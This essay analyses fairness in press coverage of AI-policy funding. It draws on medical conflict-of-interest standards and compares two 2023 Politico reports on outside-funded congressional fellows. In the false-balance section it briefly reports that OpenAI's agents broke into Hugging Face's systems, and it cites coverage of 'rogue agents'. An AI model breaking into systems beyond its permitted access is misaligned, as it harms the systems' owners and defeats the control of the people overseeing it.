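People who call the coverage unfair apply different standards of fairness, and a newspaper can meet any one of them and fail the others. Some want each side to get the same number of exposés. Others want reporters to put the same questions to everyone. *The Technoskeptic* argues that scrutiny should rise with money or power, so the bigger spender gets more of it.

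Suppose that in one year philanthropists spend $50 million on AI policy and industry spends $200 million, and that three newspapers each publish twenty investigations of this spending. The table shows how many stories each paper ran on each side, and in how many the reporter told readers what the funder stood to gain.

| Newspaper | Stories on philanthropists | Of these, funder's stake named | Stories on industry | Of these, funder's stake named |
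|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 10 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| C | 12 | 9 | 8 | 6 |

Editors at Papers A, B and C could each defend their coverage with a true statistic. Paper A runs the same number of stories on each side, although industry accounts for 80% of the spending, and it names the stake in 90% of its stories on philanthropists but only 30% of those on industry. Paper B divides its stories in exact proportion to spending but is four times as likely to name a philanthropist's stake as a company's. Paper C names the stake in 75% of its stories on each side but runs more stories about philanthropists, who spent a quarter as much as industry.

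An equal number of stories about each side is an easy standard to check but a hard one to justify. A leak, a hearing or a new bill can produce five stories about one side in a month, and philanthropists' public grant databases make some stories much easier to report than others.

If scrutiny should be proportional to money, which side deserves more depends on which money one counts. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, puts Coefficient Giving's total grants at about $7 billion. That is far more than companies active on AI spent on federal lobbying in 2023, but it covers more than a decade and every cause that Coefficient funds. If one counts only lobbying, industry is far ahead. Power is harder still to measure, because people can use it without spending money, as when the White House calls a venture capital firm.

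The best test of a reporter is whether they ask both sides the same questions, because reporters control their questions. This test misses a newspaper that investigates one side impeccably and never looks at the other, so judging a whole newsroom also requires a rough comparison of how much scrutiny each side gets. If a reporter asks two funders what they stand to gain and only one has shares at stake, the two stories should read differently, even though the reporter treated both funders equally.

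### Can a funder without a profit motive have a conflict?

Weiss-Blatt and Open Philanthropy's defenders disagree about the remaining case, a funder with a strong conviction but no profit at stake. People in medicine have argued about such cases for decades, because a researcher's beliefs might distort a drug trial as much as a drug company's money does.

The most widely used definition of a conflict of interest comes from a 2009 report by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body now called the National Academy of Medicine. Its chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* describes one as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the job, such as a patient's welfare or honest research. Secondary interests include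 money, but also career advancement, recognition and favours to friends. Most are legitimate, and they become a problem only when they outweigh the primary interest.

The committee still thought it reasonable for policies to concentrate on money, because money is easier to measure than ambition or friendship, and so easier to regulate fairly. It did not think that money necessarily corrupts more than they do.

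On this definition a conflict exists whether or not it sways anyone. The committee ignored motives because outsiders usually can't discover them and a serious attempt to do so would be intrusive. In Politico's 2023 report on congressional fellows, Tim Stretton of POGO said that Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies made its funding of the fellows "a conflict of interest". Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, denied any financial motive. His denial could be entirely true without answering Stretton, who was describing the funder's circumstances.

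Many professional bodies hold that convictions, as well as money, can create a conflict of interest. The World Association of Medical Editors, in *Conflict of interest in peer-reviewed medical journals*, lists political and religious beliefs and "intellectual passion", meaning the tendency to favour positions one has already taken. NICE, which writes guidelines for Britain's health service, has a code, reproduced in *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, that treats a clear public opinion on the matter under review as an interest if people could reasonably think it prejudicial. The code also counts holding office in an advocacy group as an interest. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *conflict of interest* entry, in a glossary for reporters, gives "a financial or ideological interest" as its example of a secondary interest.

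Some evidence supports these bodies. *Are there researcher allegiance effects in diagnostic validation studies of the PHQ-9?* compared studies of a questionnaire that doctors use to detect depression. Teams linked to its developers reported a higher detection rate for true cases than independent teams did. But the linked teams were more likely to use a proper translation and to give the two tests they were comparing within two weeks, which may explain some of the gap.

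*A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* (Bauer, Orchard and colleagues, 2025) describes how a publisher retracted three articles on abortion whose authors had declared no conflict, although several had ties to anti-abortion groups. Reviewers also found serious flaws in the articles' methods and data, so the retractions don't show that an undeclared belief is enough to discredit sound work.

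Bauer and colleagues also found that 96% of 206 publications on the subject treated non-financial interests as conflicts. But nearly half of the publications were editorials, letters and other commentary, and only six discussed actual instances of such conflicts in research or publishing. The search also relied on an index term for conflicts of interest, so it could have missed people who think the term doesn't apply, as the review acknowledges. The figure is much better evidence of how medical writers use the term than of how much convictions bias research.

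### The case against counting beliefs

*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) begins with a Scottish lawsuit. In 2005 a judge ruled against a smoker who had sued Imperial Tobacco. The judge thought the company's well-paid experts were less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones, who had devoted their careers to research on the subject. Bero and Grundy think the wider definition of a conflict of interest leads to this kind of judgment. If commitment counts as a conflict, the people who know and care most about a danger look more suspect than the people hired by the company that created it.

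They offer three rules of thumb for telling a conflict of interest from an ordinary interest.

- It must be possible in theory to get rid of it. A researcher can sell shares but can't shed her training or her life experience.
- It must push judgement in a consistent direction. Industry funding reliably favours the sponsor, while a scientist who craves fame could find it on either side of a question.
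- Its influence can spread far beyond one person. A sponsor can amplify a viewpoint across a whole field, as tobacco companies did with research on second-hand smoke.

Bero and Grundy also worry about which experts get excluded. They cite an analysis of cases in which the US Food and Drug Administration removed experts from its advisory committees for "intellectual conflicts of interest". Each removal led to a decision that favoured industry, and the agency had never removed anyone for supporting a drug or device. Editors would repeat this mistake if they stopped quoting AI researchers who have publicly warned of catastrophe but kept quoting those who have publicly promised abundance.

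Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025), in *Understanding “interests”*, defend the wider view. They argue that desire for status and recognition may motivate people more than money does, and that the two are often intertwined because reputation brings in grants, which in turn build reputation. They also doubt that professionals have one fixed ranking of duties. A doctor who does research has duties to her patients, her trial, her employer and her colleagues, and these can conflict without any of them being improper.

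Bero and Grundy's first rule seems the strongest, since nobody can ask a funder to stop believing that AI is dangerous, or that regulation is dangerous. The second is weaker because, although ambition may bias people in either direction, a settled conviction often biases them in a predictable one. People could roughly predict what the Koch network would say about AI bills from its long opposition to regulation. The third rule supports the critics of philanthropy. One person's belief has limited reach, but a billionaire who pays hundreds of people to work on that belief has the kind of reach that Bero and Grundy attribute to commercial sponsors.

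Asking whose judgement is at risk clears up much of the confusion. The Institute of Medicine's definition applies to people whom others rely on for a judgement. A company that lobbies against a bill has an interest, but nobody expects neutral advice from it. The conflict arises for the scholar, congressional adviser or expert witness who takes the company's money and is supposed to give an honest opinion. The same is true of philanthropy. A donor may act purely from conviction, but the recipient's salary is a financial interest, and it may depend on continuing to agree with the donor. A reporter can therefore ask the recipient about money without first deciding whether the donor's cause is a conflict of interest.

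### Moskovitz's Anthropic shares

Dustin Moskovitz was both concerned about AI safety and invested in Anthropic. When he pledged his Anthropic returns to philanthropy in 2023, he told Politico that he had invested for the same reason he gave to charity, "addressing safety and security issues around transformative AI". According to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025), he and Cari Tuna later moved a $500 million stake into a nonprofit vehicle to reinvest the returns.

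*The New York Times* returned to the subject on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, in an article that Matrice Jacobine (2026) excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The article dated the transfer to early 2025 and reported that the stake would now be worth billions. Levine, by then speaking for the couple, said they had moved the stake to a nonprofit, which he declined to name, so that they would not personally profit from a sale.

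Until the transfer, Moskovitz had a financial interest by any definition. As a private investor, he owed the public no neutral judgement about AI. But he was also the main funder of a charitable grantmaker, and some of its grantees advised on rules that would bind Anthropic. In that role, he fits the Institute of Medicine's definition of a conflict of interest. He also meets Bero and Grundy's three criteria, because he could have sold his Anthropic shares, their value gave him a reason to favour the company, and his grants reached a whole field. His fear of AI meets only two of the three, because it isn't something he could sell. Bero and Grundy would therefore not count it as a conflict of interest, but the medical editors' association would.

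The public pledge in 2023 reduced the problem but didn't remove it. He still owned the money, and a rising share price would have increased the budget for his causes. The 2025 transfer went further by ending his claim to the gains.

It may also have moved the conflict to an institution. *Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research* (Haarmann, Kugler and colleagues, 2026) uses a framework in which something an employer owns, such as a hospital's patent on a treatment, can put an employee's judgement at risk if the employee knows about it. If the unnamed nonprofit pays for work on AI policy, its staff may know that their budget depends partly on Anthropic's share price. If it pays only for malaria nets, the worry about AI policy largely disappears. Reporters can't tell which is true without the nonprofit's name, so it is fair to ask for it.

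Medicine offers little help with this kind of case, because only three of the 48 publications that Haarmann and colleagues reviewed mentioned research funders with no commercial interest of their own. But the arrangement may become common in AI. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that if AI shares fell, the budget for checking AI companies would shrink just as the case for checking them grew stronger. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he didn't think the group had the same personal stakes as others in the companies' rivalry. He also told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how much would come from Anthropic's donors, whom he described as a bunch of individuals.

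There is also evidence in Moskovitz's favour. On the day the shares listed, he said that Anthropic and every other leading developer "should slow down and stop racing". It's hard to see how that would help the share price. This makes a profit motive less likely, but it doesn't remove a conflict of interest, which doesn't depend on motive under the Institute of Medicine's definition.

A reporter could ask a16z the same three questions: what does the firm own, who keeps the gains, and which policies would increase them? The answers are simpler, because a venture capital firm exists to make money for its partners and investors. A story would therefore be wrong to treat Moskovitz's position as identical to a16z's, or to ignore his shares because he meant well.

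### What exposing a funder can prove

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea for benzene's ring structure from a dream of a snake biting its own tail. Benzene does have a ring structure, even though a dream is poor evidence for it. Likewise, if a foundation pays for a paper that says AI could help someone build a biological weapon, or a company pays for one on the costs of a safety bill, the payment doesn't affect whether the paper is right.

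Funding matters most when readers have to take someone's word. Anyone with the training can check a mathematical proof, so it makes no difference who paid for it. But few readers can check a forecast about future AI, or an expert's statement that a bill would drive start-ups out of California. The Institute of Medicine's committee made a similar point about people who ask to be judged on their decisions rather than their finances. It said that most of the people affected can't judge a decision, and those who can may not manage it until the harm has happened.

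An invented example shows how much difference funding can make. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system is dangerous. An independent tester would report danger 80% of the time if the system were dangerous and 20% of the time if it were safe. Because a report of danger is four times as likely if the system is dangerous, it raises the reader's odds from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%.

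Now suppose the tester depends on a funder who hopes to hear of danger, and so reports danger for 95% of dangerous systems but also for 60% of safe ones. A report of danger is now only about 1.6 times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is safe, and it should raise the reader's estimate of danger from 20% to about 28%. The funding weakens the evidence of danger but doesn't turn it into evidence of safety. If this tester reports that the system is safe, the reader should take that more seriously than the same report from the independent tester, because it goes against what the funder wanted. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a tester funded by a company that hopes to hear of safety.

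*Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research* reports that observational studies link financial conflicts to researchers who choose comparisons likely to make a drug look good, leave out unwelcome outcomes, draw conclusions that their results don't support, or never publish a finished trial. Bero and Grundy add that industry-funded human studies favour the sponsor even after allowing for the quality of the methods.

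A funder can also influence a field without biasing any single study. Bero and Grundy's example is Coca-Cola, whose sponsorship steered research on obesity towards exercise and away from diet. Every exercise study could have been honest. Deborah Raji had a similar fear about the philanthropists in 2023, that sincere people with grants would decide which questions Congress heard about. To test her fear, a reporter would have to look at which projects got money and which didn't, rather than check the accuracy of each funded paper.

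Most of this evidence concerns companies with products to sell, so it supports suspicion of corporate money more directly than suspicion of philanthropists. However, *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition* lists allegiance to a viewpoint as another possible source of bias. How much a funder with a cause biases AI research is unknown, and reporters shouldn't assume that the drug industry's record answers the question.

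### Explaining both sides the same way

The sociologist David Bloor's symmetry principle, proposed in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), suits this dispute. It requires the same types of cause to explain both true and false beliefs. Historians of science had tended to explain false theories by social pressure, religion or money, and true ones by the evidence. Under Bloor's principle, if patronage helps explain why people believed a theory that failed, a historian should also ask who paid for the theory that succeeded.

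Under Bloor's rule, a reporter would look for money, friendships, careers and arguments behind both optimism and worry about AI. Writers on AI often break this rule. David Sacks attributed Americans' distrust of AI to "propaganda money", as though advertising had played no part in persuading people who like AI. Some safety advocates attribute a venture capitalist's optimism to his portfolio but their own side's worry to the arguments.

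Philosophers have objected that this gives reasons too small a role. Larry Laudan argued that when someone has good grounds for a belief, those grounds usually explain it, and that a sociologist is most useful when the grounds don't explain the belief. He has a point, because a reporter covering an engineer's warning about a security flaw should begin with the flaw. But reporters usually investigate AI funders before anyone knows which forecasts were right. If they look for hidden causes only behind beliefs they consider unreasonable, their own opinions will decide whom they investigate.

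Symmetry in explanation doesn't require equal space for every claim. The best-known warning comes from climate reporting. *Balance as Bias* (2004), by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, examined 636 articles about global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation could explain all of it. Scientists were far from evenly split, so by following a professional norm of fairness, reporters had misinformed their readers about the state of the science.

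Simply stating the consensus may not fix this. In experiments by Derek Koehler (2016), everyone saw how many experts took each side of an economic question, and some people also read a comment from an expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at telling the questions on which experts nearly all agreed from the ones on which they were divided.

The climate example applies only partly to AI. Researchers have no comparable consensus on how likely a catastrophe is. Some prominent ones put the chance at 10% or 20%, while others dismiss the idea, so a reporter who quotes both isn't creating false balance. The facts can be clear on narrower questions. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, so a story that gave a lobbyist's assurance that agents can't do such things the same weight as the investigation's findings would create false balance, as some climate coverage did.

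False balance is a fault in how reporters present claims, so avoiding it is no reason to give less scrutiny to the funders of claims they believe. A newspaper could decide that one side is mostly right about AI, give its arguments more room, and still examine its donors as closely as the other side's.

### Six questions for comparing two reports

The obvious way to settle the argument would be to count how often reporters disclose who funds the people they quote, across a large sample of AI news. No published study appears to have done this. The British headline figures that Weiss-Blatt cites measured tone. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), which analyses the language of AI news, comes closer by reviewing earlier research on who gets quoted, including a study that found coverage favoured industry experts over academics. But readers can often tell from an article who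 employs an expert, even though they usually can't tell which foundation or company funds a think tank.

Researchers have counted funding in academic work instead. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) looked at the financial ties between large technology companies and computer scientists, and at people who wrote articles in *Nature* and *Science*. It left out articles by the journals' own journalists. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) identified funders from the acknowledgements in AI papers. Its manual analysis covered only 5% of the funding bodies, but those accounted for 74% of funding mentions.

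A study of news could use the same shortcut and begin with a few dozen large funders. It would be harder to do well, because news articles have no acknowledgements section and someone would have to trace the money behind each person quoted. Only one person classified the funders in the AI papers. Bauer and colleagues had two people read each publication independently and a third settle disagreements. That method would be wiser for a subject as contentious as AI funding.

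Without such a count, the next best evidence is a matched pair of reports, one about each side, that cover the same kind of influence. Asking six questions about each report brings out most of the differences that matter.

1. Did the reporter quantify the money? A figure helps only if readers know what it covers. A donor's lifetime giving and a company's annual lobbying bill are both real numbers, but putting them side by side misleads people. The best reports say how much went to AI policy, over what period, and how that compares with the other side.

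2. Did the reporter use documents? Filings, emails and grant records let other people check the story. Since philanthropists publish more than companies do, a story about a company may have to rely on unnamed officials, and that alone isn't a sign of lower standards. It is more telling if a reporter had comparable records for both sides and used only one set.

3. Did the reporter name the interest? This means saying what the funder believes or owns, and what it might gain, in the article where readers need it. *Designing Transparency Cues in Online News Platforms to Promote Trust* (2021) found a similar gap in how news organisations disclose their own donors. Some listed them all on a separate page, but only a handful, such as the *Texas Tribune*, pointed it out when a donor appeared in a story. Even a prominent disclosure has limits. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry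 Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) cites experiments in which admitting a conflict sometimes made people trust an expert more.

4. Did the target reply? A general denial at the end counts for less than an answer to the specific charge, placed close to it. If the target refused to comment, the report should say so. It should also say which question went unanswered, as the *Times* did when Levine wouldn't name the nonprofit.

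5. What labels did the reporter use? One can test a word by moving it to the other story. If a foundation that pays for a Senate adviser has "infiltrated" Congress, has a company that pays for one done the same? If the word sounds absurd in its new place, the reporter needs a factual difference to justify it. Headlines deserve a separate look, since editors often write them.

6. Did the reporter show influence or imply it? A meeting shows access. A bill that contains a lobbyist's wording is better evidence, though the lawmaker may have wanted that wording anyway. Better still is a draft that changed after the meeting, with an official who explains why. A report that has only the meeting should stop at access, whoever paid for it.

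Adding up the answers to the six questions would be misleading, because one serious failure, such as a false claim that money changed a vote, can matter more than five small successes. A critic who compares the harshest article about philanthropists with the gentlest one about lobbyists will always find a double standard. It is safer to choose two cases of similar conduct first, such as two outside bodies that each pay a congressional adviser, and only then read how reporters described them. Pairs of articles by the same reporter or newsroom are the most useful, because house style can't then explain a difference in treatment.

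## Congressional fellows paid from outside: two reports by one reporter

In autumn 2023 Brendan Bordelon, a technology reporter at Politico, published two investigations of people who advised Congress on AI while outside funders paid their salaries. The first, on 13 October, covered fellows paid with Open Philanthropy's money. The second, on 3 December, covered fellows paid partly by Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. The two articles are unusually easy to compare because they have the same reporter and newsroom and examine the same kind of influence.

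### October: the Horizon fellows

The first report, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, centred on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded in 2022. Horizon recruits people who know AI or biotechnology, trains them part-time for about ten weeks in how policy works, helps them find a host office and then pays them for a year or two. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) put the base salary at $105,000 for most fellows and $70,000 for junior ones.

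Bordelon found more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running the chamber's inquiry into AI rules with three close allies, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed a licensing system for advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from a job at OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, for the House Science and Senate Commerce Committees, and at think tanks such as RAND.

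Open Philanthropy first funded the programme in January 2022, with a grant of nearly $3 million, before Horizon existed as a separate body. Its list of the first fifteen fellows shows ten at think tanks and other nonprofits, three at federal agencies and only two in the Senate, with some working on pandemics rather than AI. By October 2023 the programme had fellows with at least four senators, so what Bordelon described was closer to lawmaking than the first placements had been.

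The critics he quoted thought the network drew Washington away from AI's present harms and towards rules that would suit OpenAI and Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the watchdog group POGO said congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. He also thought they shouldn't draft legislation or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain.

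Stretton's worry was realistic. When Open Philanthropy advertised the first fellowship, it said congressional fellows' work would include drafting legislation, preparing for hearings, educating members of Congress and building coalitions.

### What the recruiting papers show

Mike Levine, the Open Philanthropy spokesman, told Politico that Horizon was a separate organisation. He said its founders had initially run the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up their own legal entity, and that Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows".

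Bordelon cited a 2022 document on the interests the programme wanted in its candidates. The recruiting papers from the summer of 2021 are still online and can be used to test Levine's answer. *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, listed three things the organisers would look for: "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities", aptitude for policy work and some expertise in emerging technology. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future should be a key moral priority.

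The organisers tested for the first of these in the application form, which required a short statement on how a candidate's interests and plans fitted "Open Philanthropy's goals related to societal impacts of technology", according to the prompts they posted under the name Technology Policy Fellowship. In the question-and-answer thread *AMA the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, they named Luke Muehlhauser as Open Philanthropy's programme officer for the fellowship and said he would answer questions about the funder's "vision and decision-making".

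Levine's statement can be literally true if the consultants read the applications and made the introductions. But Open Philanthropy's priorities were a selection criterion for the first cohort, and the fellowship carried its name. A reader who saw only Levine's sentence would probably think Open Philanthropy was less involved than it was.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, gave his fullest reply in a long interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy on 30 November. He said he had run the project independently from the start and described the relationship with Open Philanthropy as "really hands-off". He also said that Horizon takes no positions on policy, that fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and that it refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to achieve specific policy outcomes. Zwetsloot mentioned fellows who had worked on checking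 AI tools for unfairness and on technology infrastructure in Africa, and one who had helped run a federal programme that distributed free Covid tests and masks.

These are good answers to the charge that a donor gives fellows orders, but they don't address selection. A funder that picks people who already share its priorities doesn't need to instruct them, and everyone involved can be sincere. The 2021 organisers were open about preferring such people. Asked how their fellowship differed from older ones, they said the experience and target offices would be similar, but that they were "particularly excited" to support people who shared Open Philanthropy's focus on the long-term effects of a few technologies.

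One of the older programmes they named was run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the subject of Bordelon's second report.

### December: the AAAS fellows

AAAS, which publishes the journal *Science*, has sent scientists to work in Congress since the 1970s. In 2023 it assembled a "rapid response cohort" of six AI specialists for the Senate. The fellows went to Senators Heinrich, Rounds, Bill Cassidy, Mark Kelly and Ron Wyden, and to the Senate Banking Committee. On 5 September, the law and lobbying firm Akin Gump published a summary of the appointments, *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023), which presented the fellows as help for senators who needed to understand AI. It named Microsoft, Meta and Google among the fellows' former employers but didn't mention who was paying for the fellowships.

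Bordelon supplied that three months later, in *Key Congress staffers in AI debate are funded by tech giants like Google and Microsoft*. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had provided about 35% of the cohort's funding. The idea had come from Craig Mundie, a former senior executive at Microsoft. Horizon, the nonprofit that the October report focused on, had given $150,000.

That last gift makes it harder to describe the funders as two opposed camps. Open Philanthropy was Horizon's founding funder, so safety philanthropy probably helped pay for the same six fellows as Microsoft and Google did. Heinrich and Rounds also each hosted both a Horizon fellow and an AAAS fellow in 2023. Senators short of technical staff seem to have accepted help regardless of who funded it. Open Philanthropy noted that 100 congressional offices had wanted AAAS's 30 fellows in 2019.

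| | October report | December report |
|---|---|---|
| Headline's claim | A network "took over Washington" | Staffers "are funded by tech giants" |
| Fellows | More than a dozen, in Congress, agencies and think tanks | Six, all in the Senate |
| Source of the money | Open Philanthropy, mostly through Horizon | Five companies (about 35%), Horizon and other donors |
| Figure for the money | Nearly $3 million for the first cohort | The companies' share, and $150,000 from Horizon |
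| Origin of the programme | A trial project inside Open Philanthropy | A suggestion by a former Microsoft executive |
| Ethics critic | Tim Stretton of POGO | Tim Stretton of POGO |

### The same questions, put to both

Bordelon did about equally well in both reports on most of the six comparison questions. In each, he said who was paying and what they stood to gain. He consulted the same ethics expert about both programmes, and Stretton's rule is at least as awkward for Nvidia, which sells AI chips, as for a foundation.

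The money is harder to compare, because one report gives a dollar amount and the other a share. As a rough estimate, if each AAAS fellow cost as much as each of Open Philanthropy's first fifteen (about $191,000 including overheads), the cohort cost about $1.1 million, of which the five companies paid about $400,000. Open Philanthropy's first grant was about seven times the companies' contribution. This supports the view that philanthropists were ahead of industry in this one channel, though a company that wants to reach the Senate can also hire lobbyists.

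Both reports relied on what the organizations they covered were willing to disclose. Open Philanthropy had published its grant and the names of its first fellows, and a biography on Horizon's website listed the OpenAI job. AAAS, as a public charity, could have kept its donors' names private, so the second report was harder to put together from public records. The AAAS fellows were already in place when the first report appeared, so this difficulty may partly explain why the second came later.

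The October report gave Levine room to answer the charges that Horizon was a front, that Open Philanthropy chose the fellows, that licensing would protect the big companies, and that someone hoped to profit. In the December report, the most useful answer was the 35% figure, because readers could see from it that most of the money had come from elsewhere.

Both headlines went further than the reporting. A dozen or so fellows, in a city with thousands of congressional aides, are too few to support "took over Washington". "Funded by tech giants" is closer to the facts but leaves out the other 65%. The takeover claim also needs more evidence, because a reporter would have to show that lawmakers did what the network wanted, while a record of payment is enough to show that a company funded someone. Nobody at Politico would have written that Google and Microsoft "took over" the Senate with six fellows,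 and the October headline should have met the same standard.

The October report was also broader. It linked the fellows to Open Philanthropy's think-tank grants, its investments and its staff's personal lives, and called all of this a network. The December report dealt mainly with a single programme. Microsoft and Google have their own lobbyists, trade associations and think-tank grants, so a reporter could have described an industry network in the same way, and it would have been much larger. This difference is the best evidence in the two reports for the effective altruists' complaint. It had a journalistic reason, since the philanthropists' network was new to most readers. But someone who read only these two articles could easily conclude that the philanthropists were following a strategy while the companies had merely made a donation.

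Both reports showed that fellows had considerable access, since a fellow works in the office every day for a year, but neither traced any bill's wording to a fellow. The October report came closer to claiming influence. Critics in it linked the network to the licensing plan that Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley were developing, and Blumenthal did have a Horizon fellow. But OpenAI's chief executive had publicly asked Congress for licensing that May, so Blumenthal could have got the idea without a fellow's help.

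### Was Open Philanthropy part of the AI industry?

One sentence in the October report shows how far it merged the philanthropy with the companies. Stretton said that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", possibly to write the laws that would govern it. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* reprinted the quotation with the word "industry" in square brackets, which usually means that an editor or reporter added it to clarify the speaker's meaning. Stretton may well have meant the industry, but with that word added, the quotation describes a foundation's fellows as the industry's staff.

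The ties behind this description were real, and some were closer than grant funding. Muehlhauser, the programme officer for the original fellowship, also sat on Anthropic's board by 2023. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy was by then married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor, still owned his Anthropic shares. Zwetsloot had spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI. Any competent reporter would have mentioned it if a pharmaceutical company's director had managed a foundation's programme for placing health advisers in the Senate.

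The tie to OpenAI was weaker by then. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant had given it a board seat but no shares, and Karnofsky had left the board two years before Bordelon wrote. Sam Altman had invested in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, which connected the two men in business but gave Open Philanthropy no stake in how Congress regulated AI.

The industry label also fits the programme badly. In its recruiting papers, the programme asked for commitment to longtermist priorities but not for loyalty to any company. Several fellows worked on biosecurity, where AI firms had little at stake. Horizon itself takes no corporate money, according to a 2026 notice on fundsforNGOs, a site that lists grants and fellowships. The label does suit the AAAS cohort's corporate donors, who made and sold the technology under debate.

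Asked to address the worry about fellows who come from AI companies, Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that some former employees are quite critical of their old firms because of what they saw there. That is plausible, but it is a better reason to look at each fellow's record than to feel assured about all of them. The same is true of the AAAS fellows who had worked at Microsoft, Meta or Google.

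It was therefore fair to describe Open Philanthropy in 2023 as "tied to leading AI firms", but not as "the AI industry". Bordelon could have written that the funder had a cause, that its main donor and some of its staff were also connected to one company, Anthropic, and that these interests might conflict. For example, a strict safety law could advance the funder's cause but cost Anthropic money. The report treated the two interests as one, which made that possibility hard for readers to see.

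The merger also complicates the complaint that reporters treat philanthropy as sinister and corporate influence as normal. Much of the suspicion in the October report was about corporate influence, and it fell on a philanthropy because of the people its donor and staff knew.

### How each story spread

The October report travelled fast, and others simplified it in the direction they preferred.

Lazzaro, whose newsletter for *Fortune* added the word "covertly", went furthest in treating Open Philanthropy and the tech industry as one. She moved straight from the fellows to the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent on federal lobbying in 2022, and ended with the need to understand "the commercial motives shaping our regulations". None of those five companies had paid for the Horizon fellows. Her readers did learn how large corporate lobbying was, the comparison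 that *The Technoskeptic* wanted from Politico, but her account put Open Philanthropy on the companies' side.

The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service whose articles other outlets may reprint for free, called Open Philanthropy "left-wing billionaire-backed" in the first sentence of its article and pointed to Moskovitz's donations to Democrats. Two of the senators it named as hosts, Rounds and Young, are Republicans. The news service printed Levine's reply and asked all four organisations for comment. But it also said that the fellows were working to shift policy towards existential risk, presenting a claim about the network's priorities as a description of what each fellow was doing.

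The New American, the magazine of the far-right, anti-communist John Birch Society, told readers that wealthy companies were paying to stir up fear of AI so that Congress would pass rules that suited their "bottom line". By the end, the article had shifted from profit to the "authoritarian playbook", in which rulers cultivate fear to justify more government control. It also reported that Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety $5.2 billion, when the real figure was $5.2 million.

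On the left, the Naked Capitalism post about "laundered" grants relied on the same report. Within weeks, people had used one set of facts to accuse Open Philanthropy of serving Big Tech, the Democrats and an authoritarian state. Bordelon isn't responsible for all of that, and his text included the replies that some retellings left out, but the phrase "took over Washington" was easy to build on.

The December report seems to have spread less widely. South Korea's The Asia Business Daily was one outlet that picked it up, in *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, an article whose headline goes on to mention "suspicions of regulatory control". This retelling made the companies look sinister too. In the United States the December report was less useful to partisans, because readers already assumed that Microsoft and Google sought influence in Congress, and AAAS, a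 respected scientific society, was an unlikely villain.

Not all coverage of Horizon was hostile, either. The Chronicle of Philanthropy headlined its interview with a question about whether a nonprofit could help lawmakers understand AI. The interviewer put the main criticisms to Zwetsloot and raised the OpenAI link. An editor's note listed two more of Horizon's donors, the Maurice Amado Foundation and the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund. The second is apparently the charity of Joe Lonsdale, a conservative investor who co-founded the defence software company Palantir, and its support would weaken any claim that Horizon is a left-wing project.

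### Staff trips paid for by industry

Companies can reach congressional aides more quickly by taking them on trips than by paying for a fellow. House and Senate rules require staff to disclose privately sponsored travel, and Sludge, an investigative newsletter on money in politics, has used those disclosures to report on the AI industry.

Moore (2025), in *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break*, described aides' trips in August 2025 to conferences and company tours with Google, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX. He pointed out that the agendas typically had few speakers from watchdog groups to balance the executives.

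The following March, he focused on a single sponsor in *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (Moore, 2026). The Innovative Future Collective, founded in December 2024, had taken senior aides to AI companies in San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London, where they stayed at a five-star hotel on Grosvenor Square. He reported that 12 of the 15 people on its advisory committee were current or recent corporate lobbyists. At least six had lobbied for AI companies and their investors, including OpenAI and a16z. A fundraising firm that works for Senate Democrats, including Schumer, had set up the group. The group says it lets lawmakers see for themselves what AI can do, but it publishes little about what the aides hear.

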